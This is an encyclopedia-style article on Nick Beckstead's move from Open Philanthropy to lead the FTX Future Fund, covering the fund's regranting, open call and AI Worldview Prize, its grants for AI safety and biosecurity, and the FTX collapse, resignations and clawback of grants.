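# Nick Beckstead's move from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Future Fund

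## From Open Philanthropy to the FTX Foundation

Nick Beckstead is an American philosopher and grantmaker. From about 2014 until 2021 he worked at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, where he came to oversee much of its giving on global catastrophic risks, which are events, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over advanced AI, that could end civilisation or permanently set it back. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had created that February. He went on to run the foundation's Future Fund, a programme of grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX collapsed a year later. Beckstead and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned, and in 2023 a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

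### Effective altruism and its donors

Both of Beckstead's employers had close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Many early members gave to charities fighting global poverty. Some members also adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Longtermist donors fund research on AI safety and pandemic preparedness, as well as efforts to recruit more people into such work.

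Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled in South Park Commons' *Holden Karnofsky fireside chat* that he met the couple in 2012, when they had several billion dollars and wanted to give it away within their lifetimes. Together they started GiveWell Labs to look for riskier bets with higher possible returns. It grew into Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky said in the *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* that it was giving away a bit over $100 million a year by 2018.

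Bankman-Fried's route was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate a large share of the income. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded several EA organisations, discussed careers with him over lunch in Boston in 2012. MacAskill told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), that Bankman-Fried then joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away, by MacAskill's guess, about half of what he earned there, mostly to animal welfare and EA groups.

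Bankman-Fried later started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and founded FTX in 2019. Estimates put his fortune at around $10 billion in February 2021 and $15 billion that August. In June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their money, as Fortune noted in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

### Beckstead before 2021

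Beckstead had once considered a similar path. He had read the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer as an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, and in 2006 he weighed graduate school against making a lot of money and donating it. He told Wiblin in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he chose philosophy because he thought he was most likely to be exceptional at it. At Rutgers University he began with the theory of knowledge, came to doubt that it was helping anyone reason better, and turned to ethics. He also co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. According to *Nick Beckstead*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he promised half of his post-tax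 income until retirement to organisations fighting poverty in the developing world.

His 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, became an early text of longtermism. Its central argument concerns the total expected well-being of every being who might ever live, which depends on how likely civilisation is to last through each period, how large it would be and how well its members would fare. Almost all of that total lies in the distant future, because humans have existed for a couple of hundred thousand years, while the Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million more and stars will burn for far longer than that. If people today can even slightly raise the chance that humanity survives that long, or improve how that future turns out, the expected benefit is enormous.

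Most philosophical resistance concerns people who do not exist yet. On a "person-affecting" view, making people happy matters, but creating extra happy people adds little or nothing, and if the great future never arrives, nobody will exist to complain. Beckstead answered that if we prevented a future full of terrible lives, nobody would exist to thank us either, yet hardly anyone thinks preventing it would be worthless. Some people influenced by economics prefer to discount benefits at a fixed rate per year of delay. Beckstead found this reasonable for comparing similar goods over a few decades, but absurd when it made a billion years of utopia in the remote future worth less than a penny.

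The empirical objection, that nobody can predict the far future well enough to steer it, is harder to settle by argument. Beckstead replied that thousands of people working on, say, pandemic preparedness could surely improve it. He accepted that someone might reasonably prioritize better political institutions over work on particular catastrophes. But over the years he had moved towards targeted work, partly because he kept waiting for better-informed people to give a decisive argument that AI mattered less than it seemed, and largely did not hear one.

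While writing his thesis, Beckstead spent a summer at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom studied existential risk, and another as an intern at GiveWell. He then worked at the institute as a research fellow for almost two years before Open Philanthropy hired him.

By his own description in 2017, the job had two main parts: grants for biological research, and grants to build up the EA community, especially the people in it who worried about existential risk. The largest science bets at that point were:

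- Target Malaria, which was developing genetic methods to eliminate malaria through mosquitoes
- Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based alternatives to animal products
- Ed Boyden's neuroscience laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology

He told Wiblin that it was mostly too early to know how his grants had gone, since he had made nearly all of them in the previous year and a half.

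He ranked catastrophic risks by how much harm to expect from them, how little money and talent they attracted, and how much anyone could do about them. AI and pandemics ranked near the top. He distinguished two dangers from AI. A powerful system might pursue goals its designers never intended, or it might work as intended and give some group too much power. He thought the movement had concentrated on the technical side of the problem and neglected what arrangement companies and states could all accept once such systems existed.

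By 2020 he had taken on a more senior role. According to a speaker biography in *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020*, he had created the programmes in scientific research and effective altruism, and oversaw a substantial part of the organisation's work on catastrophic risk. Only some of the AI safety funding within that work can be identified. Open Philanthropy lists him as the investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into a grant, on four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a new organisation working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend). It also lists him on a $175,000 grant to Daniel Dewey, its former programme officer for AI risk, for an alignment project and for helping junior researchers find useful work. These grants total about $9.6 million, which is a minimum because it excludes any AI grants that colleagues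 investigated under his supervision.

Beckstead also helped govern organisations that depended on donors. In 2017 he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the parent body of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, who was interviewing him, remarked on air that this made Beckstead in a sense his boss. The Centre's undated profile, *Nick Beckstead*, lists him as a board member of Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that hosted the Centre and other projects, and as chair of the Centre's American arm. He remained on the EV boards until 2023. Bankman-Fried had also sat on the American board until mid-2019, according to MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), so the two men had institutional ties well before the appointment.

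### How the appointment came about

The foundation Beckstead joined had begun much smaller. On 8 February 2021, FTX pledged 1% of its net fee revenue to charity and said its customers would help choose the recipients, as The Block reported in *Crypto exchange FTX to donate 1% of fee revenue to charities* (2021). Bankman-Fried expected $400 million in fees that year, which would have made the pledge worth about $4 million. FTX also matched users' donations, up to $10,000 a day.

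Early in 2021 MacAskill got back in touch with Bankman-Fried, mainly to find out whether he still meant to give his money away. Bankman-Fried said he still planned to give away essentially all of it, but probably some years later, once the company had matured. In July the FTX Foundation launched FTX Climate, which bought carbon offsets and paid for climate research.

In August, Bankman-Fried still described a corporate foundation that would primarily handle FTX's own giving. His personal giving would be "a separate thing", he said in Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Crypto-Billionaire's Nascent Approach to Giving* (2021). His interests were already longtermist in part, as he hoped to support pandemic preparedness and the safe handling of emerging technology. On 25 October, the foundation announced fellowships for people who would work on high-impact projects in the Bahamas, where FTX had its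 headquarters, according to the EA Forum's *FTX Foundation*.

Beckstead started as chief executive in November, according to his EA Forum entry, which relies on his LinkedIn profile. That date fits what MacAskill told Greenberg in April 2024. MacAskill said that on a trip to North America near the end of 2021, he met Beckstead and Bankman-Fried to discuss the foundation's strategy for spending its money. By then, he said, Bankman-Fried had already put Beckstead in charge. MacAskill does not describe helping to recruit Beckstead.

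MacAskill describes a change of plan in which Bankman-Fried now intended to give something like $100 million over the next year and work up to many billions in later years. The $100 million was about 25 times what the fee pledge would have yielded, and MacAskill refers to it as Bankman-Fried's own giving. Bankman-Fried had distinguished between company and personal philanthropy in August, but that distinction seems to have disappeared by December. MacAskill tried out a part-time, unpaid advisory role in January 2022 and kept it through the year. He also recalls that an investor who had been involved in a 2018 management dispute at Alameda emailed Beckstead to congratulate him on the job.

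No source found gives the date when Bankman-Fried first offered Beckstead the post or names a successor to him at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, the organisation's annual review, mention neither his exit nor a replacement. They write that Karnofsky was overseeing the longtermist grants, but they date that structure to June 2021, months before Beckstead left, so it cannot show who took over his work.

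### What the post offered

Beckstead was moving to a funder with a smaller annual giving budget. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million in grants in 2021, roughly four times what Bankman-Fried planned for the FTX Foundation's first full year.

The gap is much smaller when the money is broken down by cause. Karnofsky and Berger report $300 million in support for GiveWell's recommendations, which fund work such as bed net distribution and deworming. If the total includes all of that, more than $100 million was left for AI, biosecurity, farm animals, science and the EA community combined. A new longtermist donor giving $100 million a year would start at about that scale. Open Philanthropy had taken several years to reach $100 million a year across all its causes.

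At about the time of the Future Fund's launch in February 2022, Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $22.5 billion and his giving in the previous year at $50 million, and reported that he planned to donate $500 million the next year. That plan depended on the value of a young crypto business. Open Philanthropy was also expanding, with plans to double its grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025, which would have meant at least $1.2 billion a year.

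The move changed Beckstead's rank more clearly than his budget. At Open Philanthropy, he had run a large part of a portfolio that Karnofsky oversaw, whereas he was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which had hardly any structure. Fortune reported that half a year into the job, he told the Associated Press that about five people worked there and that they were still settling how Bankman-Fried's philanthropic projects would fit together.

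Beckstead's earlier remarks give mixed evidence about why he moved. In 2017 he thought Open Philanthropy was the largest foundation funding work on either AI risk or pandemics, so by his own reasoning a second donor of similar size would have mattered a great deal. But when Wiblin asked where Open Philanthropy had trouble spending its money, Beckstead described a shortage of people, above all in AI strategy, which more money alone would not fix. He also wanted EA to put less emphasis on earning to give and more on full-time work. MacAskill, speaking only for himself, has said he decided to advise the foundation because the planned sums were so large that spending them well seemed enormously important.

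There is no known statement from 2021 in which Beckstead or Open Philanthropy explains the move. For close career decisions, Beckstead used to write long documents setting out the considerations in order of importance, his main uncertainties and a default choice, and then talk to people whose judgement he trusted. He may have written one about the FTX Foundation, but none has surfaced.

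## How the Future Fund planned to give and what it gave

The Future Fund opened to the public on 28 February 2022, less than four months after Beckstead became the foundation's chief executive. The Future Fund team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and potentially a lot more if they found enough outstanding projects. They wrote that they could, in principle, deploy up to $1 billion in the same year. Only the lower figure was a plan, but some of the press got this wrong. Coinspeaker's *FTX Future Fund* (2022) reported a pledge of over $1 billion.

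The launch team consisted of Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who was a part-time adviser. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism. Blockworks counted 38 project ideas on the team's list, from pathogen sterilization technology to a new university. Nobody on the team specialised in one area. The team wanted to see how many good ideas each area produced before choosing where to concentrate.

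One early commenter asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy already worked on many of the same causes and seemed to have more money than projects. The Future Fund team replied that their work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and their worldview very similar. They hoped that new ways of finding grants would start projects that would not otherwise happen, and agreed that more grantmaking capacity would help in any case. Their primary goal for 2022 was therefore to run "bold and decisive tests" of funding models that could handle very large sums. They began with an open call and a regranting programme, and hoped to add prizes and the recruitment of founders. If these decentralised methods failed, they expected to go back to finding and launching projects themselves.

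### Regranting

Regranting gives outside individuals a budget from which they recommend grants. The idea is that their expertise and contacts will help them spot opportunities that a large funder misses. The Future Fund began in February with 21 invited regrantors, who typically had $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) report in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that by early April the fund had expanded to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000. The fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial.

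A regrantor found a person or project, handled all the communication and sent in a recommendation. Fund staff then screened it for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community, but did not ask whether they would have chosen the grant themselves. If they found no problem, they approved it, usually within 72 hours, and the foundation paid the recipient. Staff were less willing to approve money for organisations that EA donors already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things. More than 50 other people served as "grant recommenders". They had no budget, but they could recommend grants through a quick form, and staff gave their recommendations some deference.

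The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Paying by volume encourages spending, but part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the projects they had started. Regrantors who used up their budgets well could also get more money to grant.

The team's best example of speed was its grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach also had a job offer from a law firm, which would not wait for his answer. Staff approved the regrantor's recommendation within 24 hours, and Leach took the $175,000 grant to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

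By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and this was the model the team was most excited about. Beckstead and his colleagues thought they would not otherwise have known about most of these opportunities. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor, which leaves roughly $6 million that depended on deference. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants. This was the team's own assessment after a few months, and they wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new projects would go well.

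The fund did not publish the list of regrantors. Several commenters on the June update defended this decision. Jeff Kaufman expected a public list to overwhelm regrantors with requests, and Ryan Carey thought it would make the system easy to game. Another commenter, Gavin, mostly agreed but raised the risks of nepotism and weak accountability. He said the open call had previously balanced the private regranting channel, and asked how the fund would now find applicants on the edges of the movement.

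### The open call

For the open call, the team described what they wanted to fund, published examples, kept the application form short and advertised heavily on Twitter. Anyone could apply during the three weeks to 21 March. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. Beckstead and colleagues give the total as about $26 million in one place and $27 million in another.

Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. About 20% of applications got a six or higher, and the fund accepted 18% of those. These figures imply that about 60 of the 69 successful applications had scored at least six, so a lower initial score nearly always meant rejection. Staff settled a large majority of cases within about two weeks, but spent much of their time debating borderline ones. When they disagreed about a large grant, they tended to roughly estimate its cost-effectiveness.

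The team had hoped to attract sympathetic founders from outside the movement, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but it got few. Most of the applications that interested staff came from the EA community or from people already working in the fund's areas. The fund had also encouraged applicants to think big. Staff wanted projects that would start small and could grow enormously, but they received requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars up front. Biosecurity was the area where unfamiliar proposals met expectations, with grants for better protective equipment and pathogen sterilization. The open call took about twice as long as planned. Beckstead and his colleagues still thought the return on their time and money was reasonable, but they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. They did not plan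 to repeat the call in the following months.

Outsiders' poor showing in this test may reflect the deadline and the advertising more than the merits of open calls in general. A commenter called Locke_USA asked whether three weeks was long enough for people outside EA networks, many of them with full-time jobs, to form a fundable idea. Another, Minh Nguyen, had connections to both EA and cryptocurrency but did not hear of the fund until mid-April.

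The fund also drew complaints for rejecting people without explanation. In *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, Beckstead agreed that feedback had major benefits, but argued that writing detailed comments on more than 1,600 rejected applications would significantly reduce the team's output for the year. A commenter with experience at the recruitment company TripleByte replied that the company had given every candidate feedback, largely using prewritten blocks of text, and that fears of lawsuits had proved overblown.

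The project ideas competition was a smaller test. Beckstead (2022), in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, counted close to 1,000 submissions and added a category of $1,000 honourable mentions to reward more of them. By June the team had concluded that the competition and its public suggestion forms yielded less useful information than it had hoped, and had discontinued the forms.

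### Staff-led grants

The fund's own staff found and chose another 25 grants and investments, totalling about $73 million. Five of the largest made up nearly two-thirds of that sum:

- $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, for its own grantmaking on longtermist issues
- about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose parent charity had Beckstead on its board
- $10 million invested in HelixNano, for early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants
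- $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, for scholarships and a summer programme for talented high school students
- $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran the LessWrong forum and an office for EA organisations

Beckstead and colleagues did not regard these grants as a test. They had expected fairly good grants and a good return on their time, and had expected that other funders would have supported most of the best ones anyway. These expectations seemed to hold, which did not surprise them because Beckstead had a lot of experience with such work at Open Philanthropy.

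This method accounted for 55% of the money in the fund's first months. Regrantors made 64% of the grants but spent less than a quarter of the total. The new models changed who received small grants, but the fund still gave most of its money in much the same way Beckstead had at Open Philanthropy.

### How much went to AI

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received the most grants, 76, or 29% of the total, but these came to about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism received $34 million, and biological risk and recovery from catastrophe together received $30 million.

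| Funding model | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

*Figures from Beckstead and colleagues, as of mid-June 2022. Rounding keeps some columns from adding up exactly.*

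The gap comes mostly from the staff-led grants. Only one of the 25 was for AI, while ten, worth $24 million, were for effective altruism. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, many of them small. The categories may understate the fund's support for AI safety, because some money for the EA community helps people enter the field.

The largest AI project the team named was Ought's Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which received $5 million through a regrantor. Ought wanted to make AI systems easier to supervise by having people check the steps of the systems' work as well as the results. If the fund classed this grant as AI, it made up almost half of what regrantors spent on AI, and their other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000.

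The open call produced a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on the theory of alignment with colleagues and students. The team singled him out as a researcher they might not otherwise have considered. Another grant gave the ML Safety Scholars Program up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. More than 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer study and research, primarily in AI safety. AI Impacts, a research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. A $50,000 grant funded prizes for a contest to detect neural networks with hidden triggers that suddenly change their behaviour.

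The fund's awards kept growing over the summer, reaching $160 million by 1 September according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) treats the $160 million as the staff's commitments alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. The June figures are compatible with either reading. In both cases, the fund had passed its $100 million target and remained far below $1 billion. These totals are commitments, and the fund never paid some of them. For example, it pledged $7.5 million to the data publisher Our World in Data, whose founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that his trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence.

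### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September the team launched the large prizes it had been considering since February. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed their minds about AI. They thought it really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that they should focus on AI even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. An answer could change where hundreds of millions of dollars went. The contest would run for three months and also test prizes as a way of giving money.

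The contest concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world to a similar degree. The biggest awards depended on three probabilities.

| Claim | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
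| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

According to a footnote, these were Beckstead's own probabilities and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the funders. He meant them as betting odds he would consider fair. His estimate of the danger from AGI relied largely on an analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. He described the chance of AGI arriving in a given year as a curve that starts about twice as high as it ends in 2100. For the total to reach 60% by then, the yearly chance must start at about 1% and fall to about 0.5%. This gives just under 20% by 2043, which matches his second figure, and about 41% by 2070. Multiplying the 2070 figure by his 15% gives a chance of about 6% that AGI arrives by then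 and ends in such a catastrophe.

Smaller prizes included $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. At least three entries would get $50,000 each, and at least three more would get $15,000 each. The fund judged the contest itself, but a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, would independently review some of the popular or nominated entries and could award extra prizes. The team hoped the panel would reassure entrants who doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake.

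Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail, and they gave many reasons. Habryka had begun writing a case that the risk was higher, but felt stuck because he did not know which of Beckstead's beliefs the estimate depended on. Beckstead pointed him to Carlsmith's premises and said that an argument for different probabilities on those would help. He was also open to a case built on other propositions, if it gave them probabilities and showed how they led to a conclusion. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that Open Philanthropy had already paid for expert reviews of reports that Beckstead cited. He read some of the reviews as strongly critical and said they had apparently not changed many minds. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, thought nostalgebraist made the reviews sound more negative than they were.

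Michael Dickens objected that an entrant could win the main prizes only by shifting one of three probabilities. Someone who showed that the fund should work on different aspects of AI, or that another cause mattered more, could not win them. Beckstead answered that the contest was an experiment, and that the team had started with something it could communicate and judge relatively cleanly. The objection still seems right, because the team had listed having the wrong focus as one of its three main worries but offered no clear way to win by proving it.

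Nuño Sempere disliked the thresholds. Two entries might each move Beckstead halfway to one and neither would win, and an author with evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one. He proposed paying in proportion to how far an entry moved Beckstead. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes are worth disproportionately little to a funder. For example, a donor who thinks two scenarios equally likely might divide a budget evenly between them. Evidence that makes one scenario a percentage point more likely moves about 1% of the budget, and that money does only about 1% more good. A change ten times as large moves ten times as much money and improves its use ten times as much, so it is worth about a hundred times as much. This calculation assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns, but it supports paying much more for large changes, although authors would still have an incentive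 to argue only one side.

Pablo, another commenter, suggested rewarding work that made the existing estimates more secure, since a more confident donor might reasonably spend faster. Beckstead thought this would complicate the contest. He also thought the main way to make his own views more robust was to see the best arguments for quite different ones. Others thought three months was too short for anyone who did not already have an argument in mind. In response to a common request, the team let entrants publish outside the EA and AI safety forums and submit through a form.

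FTX collapsed about six weeks before the contest was due to end. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. He was very sad about the disruption to entrants and encouraged them to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy, his former employer, planned for 2023. Open Philanthropy stressed that this was a new competition, with different judges and less money.

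Open Philanthropy's contest kept two of Beckstead's three questions, which asked how likely AGI was by 2043 and how dangerous it would be if it arrived by 2070. It offered $225,000 across six winning entries, including two first prizes of $50,000 each. The total was less than half of a single $500,000 prize in the original contest. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners in September 2023, from 135 submissions.

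## The collapse, the resignation and the money

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda held much of its wealth in FTT, a token issued by FTX. This made Alameda much weaker than it had looked. Confidence in both companies collapsed, and FTX could not repay customers who wanted their money back. Prosecutors later told a jury that Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses. By 11 November he had lost nearly 94% of his fortune, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

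The Future Fund team resigned on Thursday 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) dates both events to 11 November, but Reynolds reported the Thursday resignations early that morning.

The fund stopped at once because it relied on continuing payments from the owners of FTX and Alameda, whose wealth was mostly tied up in those companies. Many foundations spend from an endowment, which would have survived the donor's losses, but there is no evidence that the Future Fund had one. Howcroft notes that the fund announced how much it hoped to spend without disclosing any endowment, and FTX's representatives would not tell her whether the foundation was part of the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy lawyers later treated the charitable donations as payments by the FTX companies. Some money may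 have remained in an account that the staff could no longer use, but nobody has reported finding any.

### The resignation letter

Five people signed the letter: Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and Avital Balwit, who was not on the launch team. They said they were resigning because they could no longer do their jobs or process grants, and because they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had been funding their work.

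They wrote that they did not yet have a full picture and were following the news online. To the extent that FTX's leaders had engaged in deception or dishonesty, they condemned it in the strongest possible terms. This caution was common that week. Karnofsky, who had never worked for FTX, also first wrote that he did not understand the situation very well. Three days after the letter, he added that FTX had very likely committed outrageous fraud.

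The team told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They apologised, gave an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could in a personal capacity, since they no longer worked there. They did not estimate how much remained unpaid, or advise people who had already received grants whether it was safe to spend them, which soon became the harder question.

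### Grants that never arrived

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 for his fees and living costs but had not yet paid. He told Howcroft that when he saw the news about FTX, he did not at first realise it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He could not, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

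It is hard to tell how many people were in his position. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and calculated that university projects had received more than $13 million. But she worked from the fund's announcements, which did not distinguish between paid and unpaid grants. In November the University of Ottawa refused to tell reporters whether Emilio Alarcon, a biochemist there, had received the $250,000 the fund had promised him for research on germ-killing plastics.

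### Clawback

People who had been paid worried about clawback. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets go into an estate that pays its creditors. If the company gave money away shortly before failing, less is left for them, so American law lets the estate recover some earlier payments, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. Having spent the money on good work is not a reliable defence.

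Howcroft describes a 90-day window before the bankruptcy filing, which would cover payments from mid-August 2022. That window applies mainly to payments to creditors. Federal law lets the estate recover gifts made in the two years before the filing if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return. The Future Fund had opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all of its grants fell within those two years.

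The estate's first requests were fairly general. In December 2022 it gave an email address for people who wanted to return money. On 5 February 2023 it asked recipients of political donations and other contributions to pay them back by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. That statement did not mention the Future Fund, but some grantees acted on it. *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Reevely, 2023) reports that the University of Toronto was already returning a $492,119 grant for a platform that collects researchers' forecasts of how social programmes will turn out.

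Other grantees waited. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many of them to "sit tight". The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims, so a cautious grantee might have had to leave the money untouched until November 2024.

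The estate's lawyers worked from a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, and decided that recovering the smallest would probably cost more than it brought in. *FTX Examiner Report*, by Molly of Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes these findings from an examiner the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. But Molly knew of many grantees who had received less than $50,000 and still got clawback letters.

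Some grantees also thought they had a moral duty to return the money, whatever the law required. In the essay *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an individual grantee who had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it wrote that it would be wrong to keep stolen money, even though the legal obligation to return it had expired in 2024. The grantee favoured returning the money to FTX's victims or donating it elsewhere.

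### Effective Ventures and two AI safety grantees

EV agreed to pay the estate $26,786,503, the total its British and American charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. EV announced the settlement in December 2023 and expected it to end the matter permanently. The money came partly from unspent FTX grants and partly from other donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. EV kept some smaller gifts from 2018 and 2019.

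Habryka later noticed what looked like a conflict with a much lower figure, $4,246,503, given by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The lower figure seems to be the British charity's share, which would leave about $22.5 million for the American one.

If the examiner's $70 million includes EV's payment, as the dates suggest, EV's settlement made up more than a third of what the estate had recovered from non-profits by then. EV was an obvious target because it had received so much money. It also had a strong reason to settle in full, because until it did, anyone donating to 80,000 Hours or another EV project had to wonder whether their money would go to FTX's creditors. EV announced at the same time that its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two.

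The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022 and had not spent most of it. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that its decision was unusually simple because other donors were happy to fill the gap. BERI, which supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings.

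Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received about $4 million from the Future Fund, could not do the same. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, explained on the EA Forum that by the time FTX collapsed, it had spent almost all of the money on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. After paying its remaining bills in early 2023, Lightcone had no money left. It asked Open Philanthropy for funds to repay the creditors, and Open Philanthropy declined.

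Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000, which was most of its cash and other assets but only about 17.5% of what it had received. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and filed a formal complaint for about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that FTX had covered for a property purchase. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and Habryka said the company that had handled it still held the deposit because nobody at FTX had been there to take it back.

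The estate also complained that Lightcone had ignored its messages in 2023. Habryka admitted leaving some unanswered while he spent months choosing a lawyer. Every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, but he now thought waiting was probably a mistake.

He also thought the law was unfair to charities that had already spent the money. A 1998 American law protects some donations by individuals who later go bankrupt, and he wanted it to cover companies and foundations too. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also pointed out that a charity has at least had some use of the money, whereas the victims have got nothing. That is a good reason to let the estate recover something from charities, but it leaves open how much a charity should pay if repaying everything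 would close it.

### Open Philanthropy's response

None of the money that Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX or its related companies. But the collapse changed Open Philanthropy's plans, because projects that had counted on the Future Fund now needed another donor. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much more selective to be. It still honoured its existing commitments and made some urgent grants.

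The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how the organisation set its new standard. Staff ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-associated funders, by asking which they would choose if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with a budget that could last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% annual return, spending 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would use it up in about 50.

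Grants in the top four tiers would still qualify, and those in the fifth would qualify under some conditions. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grants by value were in the top four tiers, and about 70% were in the top five. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have met the new standard. He called the exercise messy and said it relied heavily on intuition.

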